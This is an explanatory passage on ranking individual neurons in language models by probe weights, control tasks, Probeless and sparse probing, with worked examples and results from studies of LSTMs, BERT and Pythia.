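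The two penalties also treat duplicate neurons differently. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier must give them a total weight of 2. The L1 sum is 2 however the weight is split. The L2 sum is 4 if one neuron gets all the weight and 2 if they split it equally. With L1 alone, a tiny advantage can give one neuron all the weight and drop the other from the ranking, while L2 tends to keep both. Dalvi and colleagues wanted some of each effect because they expected single neurons to represent some properties and groups of neurons to represent others.

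They chose the penalty strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by trying a grid of values on English part-of-speech tags. Without penalties, the classifier tagged 94.01% of words correctly. An L1 strength of 0.001 cut this to 82.80%, and 0.1 cut it to 14.30%, presumably because nearly all the weights were pushed to zero. They settled on 0.00001 for both, which gave 93.40%. At that setting, dropping the L2 term would have changed accuracy by only 0.01 points, but it could still have changed the ranking.

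Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, replaced this manual choice, which they had found "cumbersome and error-prone", with an automatic search for the highest value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}\big) - \big(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{penalised}}\big)\Big]$$

$A_{\text{top}}$ is the classifier's accuracy when only the top 20% of neurons keep their activations, and $A_{\text{bottom}}$ is the same for the bottom 20%. $A_{\text{free}}$ is the accuracy with all neurons and no penalties, and $A_{\text{penalised}}$ is the accuracy with all neurons and the penalties being tested. Settings score higher in the search when they widen the gap between top and bottom neurons. Any wide gap in a later test of the ranking is therefore partly a result of how the settings were chosen, so a comparison with random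 neurons is more informative.

To rank neurons, Dalvi and colleagues sort each label's weights by absolute value, since a strongly negative weight is as informative as a strongly positive one. For each label, they take neurons from the top of the list until these hold a small percentage $p$ of that label's total weight, and add them to the ranking. They then raise $p$ step by step to 100, adding the remaining neurons in the order they first appear.

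Here is an example with five neurons, two labels and made-up weights:

| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Weight for "verb" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| B | −3.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| D | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| E | −0.4 | 2.0 |

The absolute values in each column add up to 10. At $p = 10$, neuron A is enough for nouns, with 40% of the weight, and neuron C is enough for verbs, with 60%, so A and C enter first. B enters above 40%, when nouns require a second neuron. E follows above 60% and D above 70%. D and E each hold 20% of one label's weight, but E ranks higher because the neurons before it hold less of its label's weight. The same procedure can count the neurons needed for a single property. Covering half the weight takes two neurons for nouns (A and B) and one for verbs (C).

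A neuron can get a large weight without carrying information about the property. Suppose one neuron's activation is a plural signal plus the word's position in the sentence, and another's is the position alone. The classifier can isolate the plural signal by subtracting the second from the first, so it gives both neurons large weights, although the second has no information about plurals. Weights also depend on scale, because a neuron with activations ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect. LSTM hidden states all lie between −1 and 1, which limits this distortion but doesn't remove it.

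### What the classifiers could predict

Dalvi and colleagues studied LSTM translation models and LSTM language models. The translation encoder was bidirectional, with two layers of 500 units in each direction, or 2,000 neurons. The language models processed text only from left to right. The translation models covered English to French, French to English and German to English. The language models were trained on the source side of the same data.

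The labels were part-of-speech tags for all three languages, finer morphological tags for French and German (which separate, for example, singular from plural verb forms), and semantic tags such as "location" or "month of year" for English. Automatic taggers supplied the part-of-speech and morphological labels, so the classifiers learned to reproduce the taggers' output, including its mistakes. The classifiers for these two kinds of tags were trained on 20,000 sentences and tested on 4,000 others.

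As a baseline, Dalvi and colleagues gave each word its most frequent tag. The classifiers beat this baseline in 10 of 12 comparisons, by at most 5.9 points. On English part-of-speech tags, the classifier using the translation model's neurons reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for the baseline. Because most tags can be predicted from the word alone, a classifier could score well by relying on neurons that identify words rather than neurons that represent grammar. The group's later studies check for this with control tasks, in which each word gets a random label.

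To test the ranking, they first set all but the top or bottom neurons to zero and ran the trained classifier again. They also trained new classifiers on the top or bottom neurons alone. These are the results for the translation models with 20% of the neurons, in per cent:

| Tags | Baseline | All neurons | Top, others zeroed | Bottom, others zeroed | Top, retrained | Bottom, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
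| French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 79.4 | 24.9 | 91.1 | 81.8 |
| English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 15.7 | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| English semantic | 84.2 | 90.1 | 74.2 | 20.7 | 87.8 | 80.8 |
| French morphological | 89.5 | 88.0 | 56.3 | 24.3 | 80.6 | 75.1 |
| German morphological | 83.7 | 87.3 | 53.2 | 29.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 |

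The large gaps in the zeroing test arise partly because the classifier gave the bottom neurons weights near zero, so it can hardly do well with them alone. Retraining is fairer because the new classifier can use whatever information the neurons hold. For English parts of speech, retraining shrinks the gap between top and bottom neurons from 62.6 points to 4.0. The ranking puts the more informative neurons first, but the lowest fifth still holds much of the same information. Even the top fifth beats the baseline on only two of the six tasks, German parts of speech and English semantic tags.

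After retraining with 10% of neurons, the gap averaged 25.5 points in the language models and 12.8 in the translation models across the part-of-speech and semantic tasks. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread information over more neurons, but they note that the difference between one-directional and two-directional reading could also explain the result. German also raised the language models' average considerably, with a gap of 45.5 points. On semantic tags, the language model's gap was slightly smaller than the translation model's.

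The original study did not test randomly chosen neurons, but Durrani and colleagues added that comparison almost two years later. Of the models they tested, the LSTM-based ELMo is the closest in design to the earlier ones. With 20% of ELMo's neurons active and the rest set to zero, part-of-speech accuracy was 83.0% for the top neurons, 30.8% for random ones and 15.6% for the bottom ones. On semantic tags, the figures were 81.2%, 75.8% and 58.3%. Selecting neurons by rank is therefore far better than selecting them at random for parts of speech, but random neurons do almost as well for semantic tags.

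### Selective neurons, and properties that need few or many

Some of the top-ranked neurons separate words with a property from words without it, which makes them selective neurons. In the English–French translation model, Dalvi and colleagues list the words that most activate three of them:

- Neuron 1925 responds to months. Nine of its ten top words are month names, and the tenth is "presidential".
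- Neuron 1960 responds to negation, with "no", "not", "nothing", "nor" and "neither" near the top. The list also includes "whether" and "appeal".
- Neuron 1590 responds to numbers such as 50, 10 and 51.

Other neurons have both strongly positive and strongly negative activations. Neuron 1902 has a high positive activation on the third-person present verb "Supports" and a strongly negative one on the past-tense "misappropriated", so a list of its top words would show only half of its behaviour. Neuron 1903's activation rises from strongly negative at the start of a sentence, through zero in the middle, to strongly positive at the end. A classifier trained to predict whether a word is near the beginning, middle or end ranked this neuron first. Matching neurons across models, a method with a different starting point, identified the same position neurons.

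To compare properties, Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that together hold 25% of a label's weight. In general, closed classes, which have a small fixed set of members, needed fewer neurons than open classes. Months of the year needed a couple, while end-of-sentence marks, question adverbs such as "where", and German postpositions each needed fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, as did comparable open-ended categories in French and German. The semantic tag for locations was also widely spread across neurons.

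This pattern may be due to the labels as much as the network. A classifier can recognise months by learning a dozen words, but nouns include thousands of words in many contexts, so any method of recognising them would probably need more inputs. Comparing properties is still useful because every label had the same penalties. The absolute counts mean less, since a stronger L1 penalty would have lowered them.

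The choice of penalty can also change which neurons rank highest. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used an L1 classifier to find MLP neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B that predict whether an answer is false. Depending on the dataset, the classifier picked between 4 and 10 of 348,160 neurons. When they switched to an L2 penalty and took the same number of top neurons, at most a quarter were the same, and on one dataset none were. Of the 22 neurons that L1 had picked across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it had not picked. The elastic net is meant to reduce this arbitrariness, but it is unclear how far it did so in the translation models, since the L2 penalty there was very weak.

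Dalvi and colleagues also looked for neurons that several properties share. Some neurons served all forms of adjectives, while others were specific to comparatives or superlatives. The part-of-speech ranking had a single neuron for the French future tense, which corresponded to several neurons in the morphological ranking because that ranking separates singular from plural forms. They conclude that the model represents a hierarchy of linguistic properties. But the tag sets already contain that hierarchy, because "future, third person, singular" is a subdivision of "future". Classifiers trained on such labels would tend to share neurons even if the network did not group the properties this way.

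### Removing the ranked neurons from the translation model

The tests described so far only affect the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues also set neurons to zero in the English–French translation model itself, starting with those ranked highest for part-of-speech or semantic tags. This harmed translation less than first removing the neurons most correlated across models, but more than first removing the least correlated. Removing the 50 least correlated of the 2,000 neurons lowered the BLEU score by only 0.5 points. Removing neurons ranked for semantic tags did slightly more harm than removing those ranked for parts of speech.

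Neurons that predict grammatical labels are therefore not the ones that translation depends on most. It is less clear whether they matter more than average. The network can most easily do without the neurons at the bottom of the cross-model list, so a neuron can matter more than those and still matter less than average. Removing the same number of random neurons would have been a better comparison, but the study doesn't report that test.

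### NeuroX in 2019 and 2023

Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues (2019) turned these methods into an interactive program, *NeuroX*. Users could rank neurons by statistics from one model (such as how much their activations vary), by correlation across models, or by their weight in a classifier. The screen showed a source sentence and its translation next to the ranked list. Selecting a neuron coloured the text by that neuron's activation and showed the words that activated it most.

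In the same program, users could also set selected neurons to zero and see how the translation and the overall score changed, or set them to other values to control the output. The paper's example is gender bias, where a user would find the neurons responsible for gender and adjust them until the translation has the desired gender.

The 2019 paper described the program as suitable for any neural model, but Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023) report in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* that it worked with only one translation library. Their redesigned version is a Python library that supports all models in Hugging Face's widely used transformers collection. It extracts activations, ranks neurons and evaluates the rankings.

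Much of the NeuroX library deals with practical problems. For example, BERT splits "Mauritians" into four pieces, each with its own activations, but labels apply to whole words. NeuroX can represent the word by the activations of its first piece, its last piece or the average of all the pieces. If a text has no labels, the user can create them with a word list, a search pattern or a short function, such as one that marks every word ending in "-ing".

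NeuroX's ranking methods include linear classifiers with L1, L2 or elastic-net penalties, along with several methods that don't use a linear classifier. One of these, Probeless, just compares a neuron's average activation on words with different labels. All the methods share the same three commands, which train the method, evaluate it and return an ordered list of neurons, so it is easy to run different methods on the same data. The library also includes control tasks.

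The ablation function in the 2023 version of NeuroX removes neurons from the classifier's input, whereas the 2019 version removed them from the translation model. The newer function can show that a classifier depends on a neuron, but researchers have to write a separate experiment to test whether the language model depends on it.

QCRI's project page, *What is NeuroX?*, lists studies of redundancy in pretrained models, the effects of fine-tuning, Arabic language models and speech recognition systems. Other groups have used parts of the approach. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses the classifier ranking as one of three standard ways to find neurons for a concept. With all three, masking the neurons found for one concept also made the model worse at others, so a neuron can rank high for a property without being exclusive to it.

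Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used the library to study whether models recover from losing such neurons. They took models trained to find names in text, ranked neurons for location names with Probeless, and removed the top half. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but two rounds of retraining raised it to 0.915. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half did more damage than removing the top-ranked half. Lo and colleagues suggest this is because random neurons probably don't capture coherent concepts, but in that case removing them should do less damage. A simpler explanation is that the ranking missed the neurons that mattered most to this model's performance.

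### Information the network may not use

A classifier can extract a property from certain neurons even if the network never uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies this disconnect as a main limitation of the approach, including in his own earlier work on translation. *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023), an extended account of linguistic correlation analysis, concedes that most neuron studies, including its own, leave the question of whether the network uses the information "largely unanswered".

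One reason for the gap is that properties occur together in text. German nouns start with a capital letter, so a neuron that detects capitals could rank near the top for nouns without representing nouns at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about word frequency, which also correlates with part of speech. Even if a neuron does represent nouns, later layers may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means, such as changing the activations.

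In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) used an L1 classifier to find BERT neurons that distinguish AI-written from human-written text. They then replaced those neurons' activations on human-written texts with their activations on AI-written ones. This changed the classification in only 1% to 8% of cases, but 10 to 16 times as often as doing the same with random neurons. The classification came from a second classifier trained on BERT's activations, so the experiment shows which neurons that classifier relies on. Showing what BERT itself does with them would require measuring BERT's own output.

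*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The study ranks these features once by how closely they align with the probe and once by how strongly the model's behaviour responds to them. The two rankings overlap by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. In this case the probe's weights picked out influential features better than chance, but most of the features they ranked high had little effect on the model's answers.

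## Testing whether a neuron ranking finds the neurons that matter

Dalvi and colleagues judged their rankings mainly by giving a linear classifier the top neurons and measuring how well it predicted the labels. A high score could mean that the ranking is good, or that the classifier can learn the task from almost any neurons. It also doesn't show whether the network uses those neurons. From 2019 onwards, language researchers developed tests for both problems, along with new ways of ranking neurons.

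### Adding neurons one at a time

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that classifier weights are a fragile guide, because they also depend on the penalties and on how neurons vary and correlate. They proposed choosing neurons by how well a probe predicts with them. For a given size $k$, the aim is to find the set of neurons

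$$C^\star = \arg\max_{|C| \le k} \sum_n \log p\big(v^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\big)$$

where $h_C^{(n)}$ holds the activations of the neurons in $C$ for word $n$, $v^{(n)}$ is the correct value (such as "past" for tense), and the words are ones the probe was not trained on.

There are far too many sets to try them all, so the method is greedy: it adds one neuron at a time, always the one that improves the score most. With an ordinary probe, picking 50 of BERT's 768 hidden-state dimensions this way would still take about 37,000 rounds of training. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore built a probe that needs training only once. For each value $v$, they fit a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the activations of words with that value. Bayes' rule then gives

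$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

where $p(v)$ is how common the value is, $\mu_v$ is the mean activation vector and $\Sigma_v$ the covariance matrix. To get a probe for neurons 3 and 17 alone, one keeps those two entries of the mean and the matching two-by-two block of the covariance matrix.

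This ranking treats duplicate neurons differently from most others. If two neurons carry identical information about tense, the second adds nothing once the first is in the set, so it can rank near the bottom.

They applied the method to 36 languages, using fastText, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and the last layer of multilingual BERT. They measured the share of the uncertainty about a property that a set of dimensions removes. Two fastText dimensions removed 0.306 of it on average, about twice as much as two BERT dimensions, but with 50 dimensions the gap was only 0.053. Roughly 10 fastText dimensions were enough to encode a typical property, compared with about 35 in BERT.

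Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText concentrates grammatical information more than BERT does. But they did not repeat the search on randomly rotated vectors, so their counts don't show that the original axes are special.

They also acknowledge that many activations do not follow a bell curve. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) showed how much this matters in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. They gave the Gaussian probe random sets of BERT dimensions and estimated the same share of uncertainty removed. The average estimate was −0.15 with 10 dimensions, −1.20 with 50 and −61.70 with 250. Real information can't be negative or fall as neurons are added, so these estimates mean the probe was confidently wrong on some words. Its accuracy was still usually higher than the linear probe's, so a probe can score well on accuracy and very badly on uncertainty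 removed with the same neurons.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Because most part-of-speech tags can be predicted from the word alone, a probe might also score well by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always have tag 17. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only learn them by memorising. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

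$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe predicting part-of-speech tags from ELMo's first layer reached 97.2% accuracy and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

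*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. This is a fair objection to treating selectivity as a measure of linguistic knowledge, because low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, not that it did. Selectivity is still useful as a warning sign, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probe performance.

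### Separating the ranking from the probe

Selectivity evaluates the probe rather than the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that earlier studies had tested each ranking with the probe that produced it. A ranking could therefore look better or worse than it was, depending on how strong the probe was.

They compared the linear and Gaussian rankings with a new one called Probeless, which involves no classifier. For each value $z$ of a property, let $q(z)$ be the average activation vector of words with that value. The scores are

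$$r = \sum_{z, z'} \left| q(z) - q(z') \right|$$

with the absolute value taken neuron by neuron. When a property has two values, this ranks neurons by the difference between two averages. Here is an example for tense, with made-up activations:

| Neuron | Average on present-tense verbs | Average on past-tense verbs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 4.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |

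Probeless ranks the neurons C, A, B. Because it scores each neuron separately, it doesn't push duplicates down the list or reward a neuron that only helps a classifier cancel out noise in another neuron. But it ignores how much activations vary. If C ranges from 0 to 9 on verbs of either tense, it separates the tenses poorly but still comes first. A later variant, MeanSelect, divides the difference by the neuron's range on words with the property. C's score would then fall to 0.1, while A's would stay at 0.6 if its range were 1.

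Antverg and Belinkov tested multilingual BERT on nine languages and 13 grammatical properties in layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations. They used each of the three rankings in original and reversed order, plus a random ranking, and gave the top neurons from each of the seven to both a linear and a Gaussian probe.

In almost half of the combinations, every original ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, beat the linear probe with its own top neurons. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe beat it using random neurons or a reversed ranking.

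With 10 neurons, the Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear one on six of the seven lists, but it was less selective once the lists were long enough. It won with poor neurons in most of the part-of-speech combinations. Memorisation helps with part-of-speech tagging because words such as pronouns and determiners have fixed tags.

The rankings compared differently when they were swapped between probes. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian ranking's greedy selection finds a few good neurons but then misses others, especially those whose activations don't follow a bell curve. The Probeless ranking usually came third.

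### Information the network encodes and information it uses

Even a fair probing test only shows that neurons encode a property. To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed activations inside BERT and looked at the words it produced. They didn't hide any words, so the model's task was to reproduce the input sentence. A successful intervention on tense would keep the verb but change its tense, for example from "sleeps" to "slept".

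The researchers first set neurons to zero. In most cases, this did not change the output until they removed about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words such as "and". With 600 to 700 neurons removed, it produced meaningless punctuation. The results did not differ clearly between rankings.

The model may still use those neurons, since others may hold the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a similar problem in newer models, where information can remain after researchers delete the direction a probe relies on.

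Antverg and Belinkov then shifted the top $k$ neurons from one value of the property towards another:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i \big( q_i(z') - q_i(z) \big)$$

The factor $\alpha_i$ is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest changed 49% of the words, and 37% of all words kept their base form but changed gender. Setting the same neurons to zero changed 1% of the words and never changed only the gender.

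For layer 12, the table gives the share of words that changed only in the intended way, measured at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons shifted is in parentheses.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
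| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

In multilingual BERT, Probeless had the highest share in 19 of the 24 combinations of property and layer, and the linear ranking had the highest in the other five. The results were closer in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where Probeless led in 11 combinations, the linear ranking led in eight, and five were ties. The Gaussian ranking never came first in either model, despite its strong probing results.

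Antverg and Belinkov infer that Probeless is better at finding neurons the model uses, but the test favours Probeless. The shift moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages for the two tenses, which is also what Probeless ranks by, so its top neurons move furthest. The Gaussian probe, by contrast, can select a neuron because its activations are more spread out for one tense than the other, even if the averages are the same. In that case, the shift would not move the neuron. Moving each set of neurons by the same total distance would have been fairer.

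The experiment shows that changing a few dozen neurons can alter a word's gender or tense while preserving the rest of the word. It also shows that a ranking's probing score poorly predicts how well its neurons work for such edits. It doesn't show which ranking best identifies the neurons the model normally relies on.

### Agreement between ranking methods

Nobody has a list of the correct neurons for a property, so rankings can't be checked against one. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) proposed evaluating a ranking by how well it agrees with rankings from other methods, because they hypothesized that neurons found by several methods are more informative.

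Probe accuracy can reveal little about whether a ranking has found the neurons that matter, because a probe can also do well with random neurons. In one experiment on BERT, a linear classifier had to separate words with a given part of speech from an equal number of other words. It was 81% accurate with 30 random neurons and 92% accurate with 100, compared with 96% for 100 neurons chosen by the Probeless ranking method.

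They compared six rankings in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three came from linear classifiers, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both (the elastic net of linguistic correlation analysis). The others were the Gaussian ranking, Probeless, and a method that checks how often a neuron's high activations coincide with the property. For two lists of top neurons $S_1$ and $S_2$, the overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either:

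$$o(S_1, S_2) = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

The AvgOverlap score is a method's average overlap with the other five methods. The NeuronVote score compares the method's list with a combined list in which neurons near the top of any list get more votes.

| Ranking (BERT, parts of speech) | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
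| L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Coincidence of high activations | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The paper's abstract reports over 60% agreement between rankings, but this holds only for the best pairs. The Probeless and elastic net rankings overlapped by 66% in one comparison, and the elastic net and L1 rankings overlapped by up to 64%. The L2 ranking never overlapped with another by more than 29%, although it differs from the L1 ranking only in the penalty.

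Fan and colleagues treat the Gaussian method's low score as a reason to question it. The score could also be low because the method's greedy selection skips near-duplicates that the other methods may include, so its list can differ without being wrong. The vote is also uneven because half of the methods in it are linear classifiers. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can raise each other's scores by agreeing, and that a method that found a different but equally good set of neurons would score badly.

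A direct test in larger models shows why agreement is not enough. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked units by their importance to language modelling in general. Each unit is one row of a weight matrix and produces one output of an attention or MLP layer. They removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked lowest and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Perplexity should stay low if the ranking is good.

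In Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking by average activation was almost the same with 8 sample texts as with 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Yet removing its lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity to about 140,000, worse than guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Integrated gradients, which estimates importance from how the output responds to changes, had a lower correlation of 0.965, but removing its lowest-ranked rows gave a perplexity of only 98.

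In the attention layers, the three rankings based on activations or weight sizes also overlapped more with one another than the better rankings did, averaging 0.72 against 0.63 to 0.68. Methods can therefore agree because they share a mistake. This result shows that agreement and stability can't establish that the rankings in BERT are right. It doesn't show that those rankings are wrong, because Eswar and colleagues studied general importance rather than grammatical properties.

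### Random neurons as a baseline in newer studies

Some recent studies still rank neurons by classifier weight. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) ranked neurons this way to find those that predict whether a question is ambiguous, then validated them by training probes on them. The same neurons ranked high on two datasets, which is better evidence than one high score. However, the ranking and this part of its evaluation both use the same kind of probe.

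*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares the best-ranked single dimension of an attention head with random dimensions in five models, a baseline that many earlier neuron studies lacked. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four models, the best-ranked dimension scored at least 0.969, while random ones averaged 0.65 to 0.75. In Qwen3-8B, the best-ranked dimension scored only 0.665, below the 0.728 average for dimensions drawn at random from all the candidates, although the whole head scored 1.000. Without the random baseline, 0.665 might have been taken as weak evidence that the neuron was special.

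Cavus and colleagues re-examined the "hallucination neurons" in Gemma 3 4B and propose five checks: whether unselected neurons carry similar signals, whether the selection stays similar when the data is resampled, whether it stays similar when the penalty changes, whether removing the neurons has more effect than removing random ones, and whether the same neurons appear in other datasets and models. When they resampled the training data, the overlap between selections averaged only 0.45 to 0.69. Two of the three question sets had no selected neurons in common.

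They report that the neurons nevertheless have a larger causal effect than random ones. Setting nine of them to zero lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. Their significance test compares the altered model with the original one, so it doesn't show that the one-point difference between these neurons and random ones is real.

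Comparing effects on different behaviours can also help test a ranking. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the activations of supposed language neurons with their averages and measures how much worse the model becomes at each language. If the neurons are specific to French, this should harm the model's French much more than its Spanish.

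### What holds up and what needs restating

The evidence supports the claim that linear rankings put informative neurons first. Across Antverg and Belinkov's 156 combinations, both probes did significantly better with the top-ranked neurons than with random ones, and better with random neurons than with the bottom-ranked ones. This was true even when the probe was not used to produce the ranking.

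There is also good evidence that multilingual BERT reuses neurons across languages. Spanish and French shared 70 of the top 100 neurons that Probeless ranked for grammatical number, compared with 13 expected by chance. Stańczak and colleagues used a different kind of probe and found significant overlap in the top 30 number neurons of Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic. The Gaussian ranking rarely showed such overlap, possibly because it picks different neurons from a redundant group in each language.

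Claims about how many neurons encode a property need more careful wording. With 35 well-chosen BERT dimensions, a Gaussian probe could recover most of the information it could find about a property. The other 733 may also encode that property, especially since random sets can predict parts of speech so well. The same caution applies to the finding that months need fewer neurons than nouns.

Neurons that earlier studies called "salient" or "important" for a property based on probe results are better described as predictive of that property. This correction doesn't apply to the results from erasing shared neurons in translation models, because Bau and colleagues measured how much the erasure damaged the translations.

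## Sparse probing of decoder language models

Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and four other researchers applied neuron probing to decoder language models in 2023. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* limits each probe to at most $k$ of a layer's MLP neurons and varies $k$ to see how concentrated the information about each property is. If a probe works well with one neuron, the model may have a neuron for that property. If it does badly with one neuron but well with ten, the information is probably spread over several.

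### Choosing the k neurons

Write $a_i$ for the activations of a layer's neurons on token $i$, and $y_i$ for the token's label, which is 1 if it has the property and −1 if not. A $k$-sparse probe is the solution of

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\; w \cdot a_i + b\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert_0 \le k$$

where $\ell$ is a classification loss and $\lVert w \rVert_0$ is the number of weights that are not zero. The hard part is deciding which neurons get those weights. A layer of the largest model in the study has 16,384 neurons, which allows more than 700 billion sets of three.

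Gurnee's team therefore relied mostly on shortcuts that score each neuron separately, keep the top $k$ and train a new logistic regression on them. The simplest score is the difference in average activation that the Probeless ranking uses. A slower method, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains, and repeats until few are left. The slowest, optimal sparse probing, searches for the best set and can prove that no better one exists.

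That proof is limited because, to save time, the search considered only the 50 neurons with the largest differences in average activation, and it often reached its one-minute limit. The initial selection could have excluded a neuron that helps only by cancelling noise in another neuron.

The table gives F1 scores on held-out text, averaged over models and features, with the best layer for each.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 8 | Seconds |
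|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Weights of an L1 classifier | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The quickest method does nearly as well as one that takes 180 times as long. The score for random neurons matters more for interpreting the results, because eight of them already reach an F1 of 0.755. F1 also depends on how common the property is in the test data. A probe that labels every example positive scores 0.33 if a fifth of the examples have the property and 0.67 if half do. The study's datasets include both proportions.

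### French, Go code and patents

The study covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 MLP neurons. The researchers probed for more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten categories. Some features concern single tokens, such as part of speech, verb tense, capital letters or position inside a LaTeX formula. Others concern a whole passage, such as its natural language, its programming language or the collection it came from. The rest include compound words and facts about people, such as their occupation.

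For features of whole passages, the probe received each neuron's average activation over the passage. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so the researchers then recorded the best neurons' activations on every token. They found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that were active on nearly all tokens in one context and almost none elsewhere, including one for French, one for US patent documents, and one for code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron, in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model, responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that use it. Gurnee's team suggest that such neurons help the model tell apart identical tokens that mean different things in different contexts.

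They also set these neurons to zero and measured next-token loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one context neuron raised the loss in its context by only 0.2%. In both cases the loss in other contexts barely changed, which is good evidence that the neurons do something specific to their context. Setting neurons to zero is also a fairer intervention here than in the LSTM translation models, because an MLP neuron's activation is close to zero when it is off.

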